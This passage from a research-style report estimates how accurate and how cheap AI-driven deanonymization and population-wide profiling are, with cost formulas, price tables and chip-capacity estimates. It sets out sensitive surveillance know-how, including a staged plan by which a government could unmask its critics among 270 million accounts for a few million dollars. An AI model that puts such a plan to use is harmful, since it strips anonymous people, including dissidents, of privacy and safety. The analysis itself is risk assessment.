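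Techniques also differ greatly in how well they scale. By the same formula, one face-recognition system would identify 62% of people from a single photograph when searching among everyone on Earth, while recognizing authors by their writing style fails quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. *Expanding the attack surface* reports a gentler decline for an attack on location and grocery records, with accuracy falling more and more slowly as the dataset grew. The language-model pipeline relies more on facts in the text than on style, and its performance has not collapsed in tests with up to 89,000 candidates. The scaling law doesn't settle how the pipeline would perform on larger populations, because Rocher and colleagues count correct matches without holding precision at a fixed level.

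A more specific reason for caution is that a shortlist of 100 is harder to make in a larger pool. Among 89,000 accounts, the right one has to be a closer match than all but about one stranger in 890. Among 100 million, it has to be closer than all but one in a million. Many accounts that make the first shortlist would miss the second, and the Reason stage can't choose an account that isn't on the shortlist. The attacker could lengthen the shortlist to 10,000, but at the prices above, reading it would cost about $1 per target instead of 1 cent. The estimate for 1 million candidates extends the data about elevenfold and seems reasonable, but the one for 100 million extends it more than a thousandfold and is close to a guess.

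### When most accounts have no match

Every target in the pool-size test had an account to find, which a real attacker can't count on. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision falls as matches become rarer:

Precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that are findable, meaning they have a match. TPR, the true positive rate, is recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of findable accounts that get the wrong name. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of unfindable accounts that get any name. TPR, FMR and FPIR depend on the attack and its cutoff, while π depends on whom the attacker targets.

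Take an attack with a recall of 55%, which puts the wrong name on 6% of findable accounts and some name on 1% of unfindable ones. For a million accounts the formula gives:

| Accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 550,000 | 60,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 55,000 | 15,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,500 | 10,500 | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55 | 10,005 | 0.5% |

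In the last row, the attacker correctly names 55 people and wrongly names more than 10,000 innocent ones. Private investigators charging the previous section's $72 an hour and spending ten minutes on each name would need about $120,000 to check them all, or $2,200 per correct name. The assumed 1% error rate may be too low. The location agent that Thees and colleagues tested wrongly named 1 of 16 unfindable people. At that rate, a million accounts would yield about 62,000 wrong names, but 16 people are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

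An attacker can raise the cutoff and accept fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues report that in the Reddit test, the attack still reached 9% recall at 90% precision when only 1 account in 10,000 had a match. For a million accounts, this would mean 9 right names and 1 wrong one, which is impressive if it holds. But it requires an attack that wrongly names no more than about one in a million accounts that have no match, and the researchers had only 5,000 such accounts to test. A single mistake among them would correspond to 200 wrong names per million, so the reported precision is possible only if the attack made no mistakes above the cutoff. Zero mistakes in 5,000 tries is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as 0.06%, or 600 wrong names for every 9 right ones. The true rate could also be far lower, and it would take a much larger test to find out.

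### Test users who had linked their own accounts

The Hacker News users in the matching test had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their forum profiles. People who do that aren't hiding, and may write more freely about their work than someone who wants to stay anonymous. The flyingpenguin post treats this as the study's main flaw. Its writer argues that people who really need anonymity already construct their online personas with an investigator in mind, and that a few false details about location or job would ruin the match.

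Lermen and colleagues accept that their data may overstate how well the attack works in the real world, even with direct identifiers removed. They argue that nobody can check a match for a person who has never revealed who they are, so any test with known answers has to use people who have. Splitting one Reddit account in two avoids relying on such people, but people may behave differently on truly separate sites. Lermen and colleagues take the attack's success across several setups as a sign that it generalizes. However, the setups are biased in the same direction, which weakens that argument. The Reddit history test, for instance, admitted only users with at least three years of activity and 200 comments.

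Some evidence supports the claim that false details make people harder to identify. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones in 143 of their generated interviews, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. The best model still named the right person in 57% of them, and several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Wen and Li also knew exactly which facts to change, while an ordinary user would have to guess.

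The post's writer also suspects that the models had memorized the forum profiles. Lermen and colleagues think memorization can't explain everything, since more reasoning effort improved the results and LinkedIn pages were probably not in the training data. Memorization does contribute to some attacks. Without web search, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people in Wen and Li's generated interviews. This makes it cheaper to identify people who are already well documented online, because the attacker doesn't pay for searches, but it should help much less with everyone else.

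Wen and Li's two experiments give a rough idea of how large the bias is. Their best agents named nearly half of the people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, but could verify a match for only 3.4% of the real anonymous interviews. Part of the gap exists because the second experiment used a smaller model and a stricter standard of proof. At a 3.4% success rate and $1 to $4 per attempt, each correct name costs between $29 and $116, about twenty times as much as in the Hacker News test.

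## What would it cost to cover a whole population?

At list prices in late 2026, a model could read 50,000 tokens of text written by each American adult for about $1.5 million. Using a web-searching agent to investigate 270 million anonymous accounts would cost between $270 million and $1.1 billion, and compiling a full dossier on every adult would cost about $27 billion. An attacker could also screen everyone cheaply and closely investigate only a small share, for roughly $7 million to $15 million.

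### The cost of one pass

The yearly cost of an attack is:

Yearly cost = N × P × (M + S + H × C) + F

N is the number of people or accounts covered, and P is the number of passes per year. M is the cost of model use per person, and S is the cost of searches and data per person. H is the share of results that a human checks, and C is the cost of one check. The unit cost is M + S + H × C. F covers expenses that don't depend on the number of passes, such as engineers and storage.

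The cheapest attack is a text screen, in which a small model reads the text an attacker already holds on each person and writes a short profile. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading 50,000 tokens per person, somewhat more than tidewrack's four years of posts, would cost 0.5 cents. At $0.40 per million, writing a 1,000-token profile would cost 0.04 cents. Covering 270 million people would cost $1.46 million, assuming one pass and no searches, human checks or fixed costs.

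The table applies the same formula to the deeper attacks from the previous two sections, plus a cheaper kind of dossier.

| Attack | Cost per person | One pass over 270 million |
|---|---|---|
| Text screen | 0.54 cents | $1.5 million |
| Attempt to name an account's owner with a web-searching agent | $1 to $4 | $270 million to $1.1 billion |
| Short dossier of 70 to 100 facts | Under $3 | Under $810 million |
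| Dossier that answers 55% of intrusive questions | $16 | $4.3 billion |
| Full dossier of 12,800 words | $100 | $27 billion |

The short dossier comes from *Profiling for Pennies*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and affiliations of 30 consenting researchers. Depending on the model, the agent used 330,000 to 680,000 tokens and collected 70 to 101 facts per person on average. About 92% of the facts were accurate with GPT-4o and 93% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 79% with GPT-4.1. Human experts spent 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all of them correct. The agent's totals are close to the most such an agent can find, because academics publish their work, employers and career histories, while most of the 270 million adults have left much less to collect.

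The cost in the deanonymization row may be too high for newer models. At GPT-6.1 Terra's price, each attempt by Wen and Li's agent would cost 7 cents instead of 14, or $19 million for 270 million accounts, before search fees. N in this row is the number of accounts, not adults.

### Checking the assumed prices

Several models sell at or near the prices assumed for the text screen. In November 2026, Google Cloud charged the assumed $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list had GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Both companies halve these prices on a discounted tier. Google's discount covers batch processing, which returns results later, when Google has spare capacity. An attacker working through a whole population has little reason to pay for instant answers.

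Newer models in the same Google line cost more. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges more than the assumed price for its V4 Flash model and doubles its rates during peak hours, according to its *Models & Pricing*. But V4 Flash is open-weight, so other companies can run it, and the hosting company Doubleword sells the same version for less than half of DeepSeek's lowest rate. The table gives the cost of the same text screen with each of these models and, for comparison, with OpenAI's strongest model.

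| Model and seller | Price per million tokens, read / written | Text screen of 270 million | With batch or similar discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, from Doubleword | $0.09 / $0.18 | $1.3 million | $0.7 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from Google Cloud | $0.10 / $0.40 | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| V4 Flash, from DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.22 / $0.66 | $3.1 million | Already off-peak |
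| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from Google Cloud | $0.25 / $1.50 | $3.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Google Cloud | $0.30 / $2.50 | $4.7 million | $2.4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | $10 / $50 | $149 million | $74 million |

The screen costs between $0.7 million and $5 million with small models, so the $1.5 million estimate is reasonable. The attacker's choice of model affects the cost far more than the choice of seller, since Astra costs about 100 times as much as Luna.

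The assumption of 1,000 written tokens is less safe, because many models reason at length before they answer and providers charge for that reasoning as written text. If Luna wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning about each person, the screen would cost $2.2 million instead of $1.5 million.

The simplest version of the system that Du and colleagues built read 38,843 tokens and wrote 2,689 to profile a Twitter account. At the assumed prices, that costs 0.5 cents, almost the same as the screen. The full four-agent version costs 1.3 cents, or $3.4 million for 270 million people. But those accounts held only about 3,400 tokens of tweets each. If token use grew in proportion to the text, running the full version on 50,000 tokens per person would cost about 19 cents each, or $50 million in total.

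### Searches, records and storage

One web search costs at least as much as reading a person's entire posting history. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and Google charges $14 per 1,000 after a small free allowance. *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (2026) lists Google's Custom Search at $5 per 1,000 queries and plans from the reseller SerpAPI that range from $25 a month for 1,000 searches to $275 for 30,000. At these prices, one search costs between half a cent and 2.5 cents, while reading 50,000 tokens costs half a cent.

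At the Custom Search and Google rates, 20 searches per person would therefore cost 10 to 28 cents, or $27 million to $76 million for one pass over the population. An attacker could avoid that expense only by building a search index, scraping results without paying, or working from data already collected. According to the Thai study, search engines are getting better at blocking scrapers, so scraping may not work at this scale for long.

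An attacker also pays for the model to read the search results. OpenAI charges for this text at the model's usual rate, and for two of its older small models it counts a flat 8,000 tokens per search. If 8,000 is typical, reading the results of one search costs less than a tenth of a cent with Luna but 8 cents with Astra, which is eight times the search fee. An attacker would use a small model to read the results and a strong one only to interpret them.

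Searching costs much less per person when each search finds a list of people. The Thai study estimates that an attacker could gather more than a million sensitive records for a few hundred dollars. At $5 per 1,000 queries, $300 buys 60,000 searches, so each search would have to find about 17 records on average. That is plausible for spreadsheets and membership lists that organizations have left online, but looking up 270 million people one at a time would not bring the same savings.

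In a text screen, buying records can easily cost more than running the model. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, and platforms that sell access to their users' posts often negotiate prices with each buyer, but the formula can be applied to any price. Records that cost half a cent per person would roughly double the cost of the screen. At 10 cents per person, the data would cost $27 million and make up 95% of the total.

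Storing the data is cheap unless the attacker rents searchable storage. At about four characters per token, 50,000 tokens on each of 270 million people come to about 54 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day to store files in a form its models can search, so a year of storage would cost about $1.8 million, more than reading the collection once.

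Providers also limit how fast a customer can send requests. DeepSeek allows 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4 Flash. If each request took 30 seconds, one customer would need about five weeks to screen 270 million people. Google Cloud asks customers who want more than a million search-backed requests a day to contact its sales staff. At a million a day, one request per person would take nine months. To go faster, an attacker would need several providers, a special contract or their own hardware.

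### What changes the total most

The amount of data on each person matters most for an attacker who already holds private communications. Screening ten times as much text, 500,000 tokens per person, would cost $13.6 million. Screening a thousand photographs per person would cost $7 million to $35 million at the same price per token, since Google's models use roughly 258 to 1,290 tokens per photograph.

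Speech is far more expensive to cover than text, because the attacker has to transcribe it first. The average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, according to earlier research cited in *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026). That is about two hours of talking. Google charges about half a cent per minute to transcribe recordings, so a day's speech costs 60 cents and a year's costs $219. For 270 million adults, transcription would cost $59 billion a year, while reading the transcripts would cost about $210 million. Transcribing just five minutes of phone calls per person per day would cost $2.5 billion a year. An attacker who ran an open-weight speech model on their own computers would probably pay much less, but the gap between transcription and reading costs is wide enough that recordings are likely to stay protected longer than text.

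A full screen every month would cost $17.5 million a year, and a daily one $532 million. An attacker who reads only new posts would pay far less. Suppose each person's 50,000 tokens accumulated over ten years, so they add about 420 a month. Each month, the attacker can give the model the new posts and last month's 1,000-token profile, and have it write an updated profile. Each update costs about a twentieth of a cent, and twelve of them cost $1.8 million for the whole population, about the same as a single full screen. Daily updates would cost $49 million, almost all of it spent on rewriting profiles that hadn't changed, so a sensible attacker would update a profile only when the person posts something. Names found through deanonymization need updating even less often, because an account usually keeps the same owner.

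Human checking can cost more than everything else in a text screen. At the private investigators' $72 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $12, so checking one person in 2,200 would cost as much as having the model read everyone's text. Checking 1% of the population would take 450,000 hours, a year's work for about 225 full-time staff, and cost $32 million. An agency that paid its analysts $10 an hour would spend $4.5 million on the same checks, three times the cost of running the model.

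Labor makes up a smaller share of the cost of the more expensive attacks. Checking 1% of deanonymization attempts for ten minutes each would add 12 cents per account to a cost of $1 to $4. Reading every $100 dossier in full would add about $60 per dossier, or $16 billion in total. The fixed cost of ten engineers, at an assumed $300,000 each, would be $3 million a year, which is twice the cost of the text screen but a tiny fraction of the cost of a billion-dollar search.

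### Screening everyone, then investigating a few

An attacker saves the most by using a cheap method to choose the targets for an expensive one. Suppose a government collects posts from 270 million anonymous accounts and wants to find its most active critics. It screens the text of every account for $1.5 million and selects the 1% that look most relevant. It then uses an agent to name the owners of those 2.7 million accounts, at $1 to $4 each, for $2.7 million to $10.8 million. Finally, it orders $100 dossiers on the 27,000 people it considers most important, for another $2.7 million. The total is about $7 million to $15 million, compared with $27 billion for dossiers on everyone.

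The same approach works with models of different strengths. Having Astra read every account would cost $149 million. If Luna read them all and Astra read only the 1% that Luna flagged, the cost would be about $3 million.

Researchers already build their attacks this way to save money. The agent in the short-dossier test has a model score each search result for relevance, novelty and likely value, based on a brief excerpt. It opens only the pages that score well and condenses each one before using it. In their test on Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues first used simple rules to delete empty comments, very short replies and bare links. A cheap model then labeled the remaining comments as relevant or generic, and a more expensive model summarized only the relevant ones. This would cut the cost of reading by more than half if 80% of comments were generic, at Google's current prices of $0.50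 per million tokens for Gemini 3 Flash and $2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A text screen can also serve as the first step in bulk deanonymization, because it produces the account summaries that the pipeline in the previous section starts from. Matching would cost about 1.1 cents per target if GPT-6 Luna chose from each shortlist of 100 and GPT-6.1 Terra checked the choice. Summarizing 270 million accounts and 270 million named profiles and then matching them would cost around $6 million, excluding the embedding search. But nobody has tested the pipeline on a pool anywhere near that size, and it might need shortlists of 10,000, which would cost about $135 million to read.

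Any screen loses some of the people the attacker is looking for, and later stages can't recover them. In the Reddit test, the 15-candidate shortlist included the right account about 80% of the time, so even a perfect model choosing from that list would have missed the other 20%. If a screen catches 80% of the targets and the next stage correctly identifies 60% of those, the attacker identifies 48% overall.

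False alarms determine how much the later stages cost. Suppose the government is looking for 27,000 people, or one in 10,000, and its screen catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags about 21,600 real targets and 2.7 million other people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged are real targets. Naming all the flagged accounts costs $2.7 million to $10.9 million, almost all of it spent on the wrong people. The same stage would cost $13.5 million to $54 million if the false alarm rate were 5%, and about $0.3 million to $1.2 million if it were 0.1%. Spending a little more on the screen to avoid false alarms can therefore save several times the extra cost.

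The savings also depend on the attacker knowing what to look for. A government searching for critics can describe them to the screening model, but a company that wants to know everything about everyone, in case it becomes useful later, can't rule anyone out and has to pay for every dossier.

### Could the world's chips handle it?

A text screen of 270 million people uses about 13.8 trillion tokens, and the world's AI chips could process them in minutes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The paper calculates how long they would take to process text and to move data in and out of memory, then adjusts the result to match 111 measured runs.

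The chips' speed depends heavily on how much text each request contains. With 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, they could write about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 read, they could write only 500 million. For the text screen, an attacker could split each person's text into two requests of 25,000 tokens each. At that length, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second, enough for 6 million requests, and would finish all 540 million requests in 90 seconds. An average rack of 72 chips would need about 50 days to do the same work. The cheap models in the price table are probably smaller than Kimi K2.6, and so would run faster.

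The number of tokens that deeper attacks would use can also be compared with the number companies already process. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second, counting reading and writing. Google alone processes 1.2 billion a second.

| Attack on 270 million people | Tokens needed | Equivalent in worldwide token traffic |
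|---|---|---|
| Text screen | 14 trillion | 46 minutes |
| Web-searching agent, at GPT-5.6 Terra's token use | 17 trillion | 56 minutes |
| Short dossier | 90 to 184 trillion | 5 to 10 hours |
| $100 dossier, if all the money bought tokens at $1 to $5 per million | 5,400 to 27,000 trillion | 12 to 63 days |

The last row is an upper estimate, because part of each $100 went to searches and data rather than tokens. Even so, dossiers on everyone would probably need a noticeable share of the world's token production. Epoch AI estimates that capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, so providers might be unable to fill such an order at list prices. A text screen would not face this constraint, because it would use less than an hour of current traffic.

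Electricity wouldn't prevent a screen either. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI data centers in the United States could use 326 terawatt-hours in 2028, enough for about 650 quadrillion tokens a year at 2024 efficiency. That is 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, about ten times what a model would need to read everything that person says. At their 0.0005 watt-hours per token, a text screen would use 6.9 gigawatt-hours, or about $480,000 at an industrial rate of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The real cost should be much lower, because their figure is for tokens that a model writes. A screen consists almost entirely of reading, which takes less energy per token because the chips process many tokens at once.

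## How fast are the prices of AI models falling, and can that continue?

Between early 2024 and late 2025, the cost of a fixed quality of work from a model fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. It fell faster for abilities that only the newest models had, and much more slowly for simple ones, such as guessing a writer's age from their posts. These rates apply only to model use, because search fees, data prices and the wages of human checkers follow separate trends.

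### Three prices that move differently

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen the most. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, tracks the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The chapter gives the period as about 18 months, but the dates are 23 months apart, so the price fell about 20-fold a year, not 40-fold. Much of the fall came at once, when OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023. After that, the price fell about 8-fold a year.

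The price per token of OpenAI's best model has fallen by only about half since 2023, and it has more than doubled since 2024. Epoch AI combines the prices for reading and writing into one figure by assuming three tokens read for every token written. On that blend, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its launch in March 2023, and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the previous section's price table, costs $20.

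The bill for a finished task depends on the number of tokens as well as their price, so it can rise while both of the other prices fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) added up what it cost to run each new model on standard tests. The cost rose over time for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, it stayed about flat on average but reached thousands of dollars for some models. Newer models are often larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

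Attackers may also respond to lower token prices by ordering longer dossiers instead of saving the money. The dossier agent that Paleka and colleagues tested needed only $16 to match the private investigators, but the team spent about $100 per person on the full dossiers. This forecast is about when a given result becomes affordable, so the fixed-capability price is the right one to use.

### How researchers measure the decline

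In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat. For each score on each test, it listed every model that reached the score at a lower price than all earlier models, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and score, with a median of 50. Using only prices from January 2024 onward, the median was 200. The study excluded reasoning models because their long answers make the price per token misleading.

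The published prices reproduce both ends of that range. At the slow end, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test cost $3.25 in June 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, a 27-fold fall in 18 months, or 9 times a year. At the fast end, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a fall of about 900 times, but the line runs through only four models.

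A fall by a factor of 900 a year is a poor forecast. At that rate, a price of $7.50 in May 2024 would have dropped below one cent a year later, but in November 2026 the cheapest model in the previous section's price table still cost about 11 cents on the same blend. Even the middle of the range depends on how the trend line is fitted. Epoch AI reports that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year, but its line starts well above GPT-4's actual price and ends below the last model's. The actual first and last prices imply a factor of about 26 a year.

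Gundlach and colleagues used a method that counts the extra tokens. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for that model, using archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit function stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast cost changes at a fixed score. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For all models together, it fell about half as fast. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is based on 21 data points and is consistent with no decline.

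The researchers say their figures are lower than Epoch AI's because they counted reasoning tokens, included many more models, and used data that began after the first price cuts of 2023. Epoch AI checked whether the cost of running whole tests had fallen as fast as the price per token, and found broadly similar trends. The largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold fall per year.

A third approach tracks prices within each market tier. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Mingdeng Du (2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, or falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These rates look slow because models in each tier also improve. An economy model of 2026 is far better than one of 2023, so buyers receive most of the progress as higher quality rather than lower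 prices.

| What stays fixed | Period | Fall per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test, by price per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, by price per token | November 2022 to October 2024 | About 20 times | Calculated from Stanford HAI's prices |
| Score on a test, by cost of the whole test | April 2024 to October 2025 | 5 to 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
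| Place in the economy tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 times | Calculated from Mingdeng Du's half-life |
| Place in the middle tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 times | Calculated from Mingdeng Du's half-life |
| OpenAI's best model | March 2023 to November 2026 | 1.2 times | Calculated from launch and list prices |

### Which trend profiling follows

How fast prices fall depends largely on how new an ability is. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found that the cost of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the cost of the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. If only a large new model can do a task, the price drops sharply when a small model first matches it. Once the smallest models can do the task, further savings have to come from better chips and serving software. The price of an ability therefore tends to drop steeply for a year or two and then level off.

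The price of the text screen in the previous section has probably leveled off. GPT-4 could already infer traits from Reddit comments in 2023, and by December 2024 a model that matched GPT-4o on several tests cost $0.12 per million tokens. Nearly two years later, the cheapest models in that section's table cost $0.11 to $0.20. Even smaller models may cost less, and today's models perform better for their price, but the list price of reading a population's posts has not fallen much since 2024.

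The cost of the four-agent Twitter profile fell in the same way over a longer period. Du and colleagues paid $0.59 for the profile at GPT-4 prices that match GPT-4o's launch price in May 2024. The same tokens cost 1.3 cents at late 2026 prices for small models. That is a 45-fold fall in two and a half years, or about 4.6-fold a year, and most of it happened in the first nine months.

Linking an anonymous account to a name takes harder reasoning, because the model has to weigh many partial clues. The price of doing this is still falling. Wen and Li's agent would have cost 14 cents per attempt with GPT-5.6 Terra and 7 cents with GPT-6.1 Terra, both released in 2026. Compiling dossiers, the newest ability of the three, requires an agent to plan long searches and notice contradictions between sources, so its price should follow the steep trend that Gundlach and colleagues found at the top of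 the scale.

Test scores can exaggerate all of these price declines. Epoch AI warns that developers may accidentally train on test questions or use their knowledge of a test to guide training, so a small model that matches GPT-4o on a science test may be worse at interpreting tidewrack's remark about the ferry. In Du and colleagues' profiling test, it took four agents running the open-weight Llama-3, and so more tokens, to beat one GPT-4 agent.

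### What makes models cheaper

Better chips contribute the steadiest part of the price decline. Stanford HAI estimates that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, or by a factor of 1.4. If prices fell only at that rate, a $100 dossier would still cost about $34 in three years.

Better algorithms contribute more. Gundlach and colleagues isolated their effect by looking only at open-weight models, whose prices stay close to cost because many companies can host them and compete. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they were left with a decline of about 3 times a year. Multiplying this by the hardware factor gives about 4.3 times a year. The rest of the 5-to-10-fold decline, a factor of 1.2 to 2.3, would then come from competition and other changes in pricing.

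A larger number often appears in discussions of algorithms, and it measures something else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing power needed to *train* a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much ability extra computing power buys. They found that ability rises by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. Among leading models, ability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year, so the yearly saving is:

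exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The three families gave very different answers, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

When training becomes cheaper, the cost of running a model falls by a smaller factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that running cost is proportional to a model's size, which grows with the square root of training compute. If that holds, a sixfold saving in training cuts running cost by a factor of about 2.4. This is close to the factor of 3 that they measured from prices, although the two estimates share some assumptions about how models scale.

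Much of the algorithmic gain takes the form of smaller models. According to Stanford HAI (2025), the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, as comparable on several tests to Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion. But on the one test the chapter charts, a mathematics exam, OLMo 3 scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%.

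Serving software helps lower prices by processing many requests together and by quantization, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits. Quantization has limits because removing too many digits makes the model worse. The investment firm a16z listed it among the areas where further rapid gains are less certain, and warned that the overall decline in prices may slow.

Competition has mattered most in the middle of the market. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in the price of models with middling scores that did not occur among open-weight models, which suggests that sellers cut their margins. At the top of the market, margins have risen. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, recalls that OpenAI lost money on every GPT-4 request it served on the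 chips of the time. He estimates that Anthropic now earns as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt of computing power, which costs $10 million to $15 million.

### List price and running cost

If Patel is right, a customer of the most profitable lab pays 3 to 5 times what the computing costs. An attacker who uses that lab's models cannot avoid the markup, because the lab does not release them, but one who uses open-weight models can. Patel says anyone who rents a rack of chips, downloads a good open model and sells access to it will earn more than the rack costs. Competition among such hosts explains why Doubleword sells DeepSeek's V4 Flash at about a third of DeepSeek's own off-peak price.

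An actor with its own rack would pay even less for a text screen. By the previous section's estimate, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 50 days for the screen. If the rack draws 0.14 megawatts, a year of its time costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million at Patel's prices, and 50 days cost $190,000 to $290,000. The list price of the same screen was $1.5 million, or $0.7 million with a batch discount.

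The saving depends on keeping the rack busy. A company that rents one for a year, runs a single screen and then leaves it idle pays as much as it would have at list price. An intelligence agency with racks that would otherwise sit idle overnight pays only for electricity. Fifty days at 0.14 megawatts uses 168 megawatt-hours, which costs about $12,000 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus cooling. Data and staff make up nearly all of that agency's costs, so the price of tokens has almost stopped mattering to it.

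### How far open-weight models trail

Once an open-weight model can carry out an attack, a provider's safeguards can't stop anyone who has the hardware to run that model. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore roughly how long providers' safeguards can hold back a new kind of attack.

Open models' lag behind closed ones has shrunk since 2023, though not steadily. By SemiAnalysis's composite score, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until July 2024. DeepSeek V3 came close to GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The performance gap has since widened on some measures. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that, in a ranking based on users' votes, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by about 3.3% in March 2026.

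Estimates of how far open models lag behind range from three to ten months. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The private tests are probably the better guide to an unfamiliar task such as profiling, since developers can't have trained on their questions. Forecasts that the gap will close deserve caution. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolates from a shrinking gap in Artificial Analysis benchmark scores, but Epoch AI's two estimates show the lag growing slightly.

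Open models' lag behind closed ones no longer matters for most of the attacks in this report. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's deanonymization test ran open-weight models, and since the end of 2024 open models have been about as good as GPT-4o, which is good enough for trait profiles. Provider safeguards still limit attacks that need the newest agents, but probably for less than a year in each case. Patel adds that labs have begun to hold back their strongest models. Customers then have less to gain from a closed model, and open models need to catch up only with what the labs have released.

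### Will prices keep falling?

The main argument that price declines will slow is a shortage of chips. Patel says computing power, which had been priced at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, has started to get more expensive. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take much more, which would raise costs for everyone else. Supply responds slowly. Stanford HAI notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Patel says suppliers further up the chain, such as the makers of mirrors for chipmaking machines, have been slow to plan for the demand.

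Some prices have already gone up. On Epoch AI's blend, the price of Google's cheapest line rose from about 18 cents per million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 56 cents for version 3.1 and 85 cents for version 3.5. The newer versions are better, but customers who want text read as cheaply as possible can save money only as long as Google keeps the old one. DeepSeek doubles its rates at peak hours, which suggests that capacity is scarce. OpenAI, by contrast, cut the input price of its smallest model from 20 cents to 10 between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

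Electricity is a weaker constraint for now. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?*, an article on the work of Litowitz and colleagues, attributes the current bottleneck to a shortage of installed chips and data centers. It also describes how cheaper tokens increase total use, as cheaper steam power once increased coal consumption. If demand grows faster than supply, chips can stay scarce for years even though each one does more work.

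However, a shortage raises prices once, while better algorithms lower them every year. If the price of computing power quadrupled, from $12.5 million to $50 million per megawatt, algorithms that became 3 times as efficient each year would offset the increase in about 15 months. Patel also estimates that the newest chips do 3 to 5 times as much work per watt as the previous generation. According to the Chicago Booth article, today's chips use about 50 quintillion times the theoretical minimum energy per token, so physical limits leave plenty of room for improvement.

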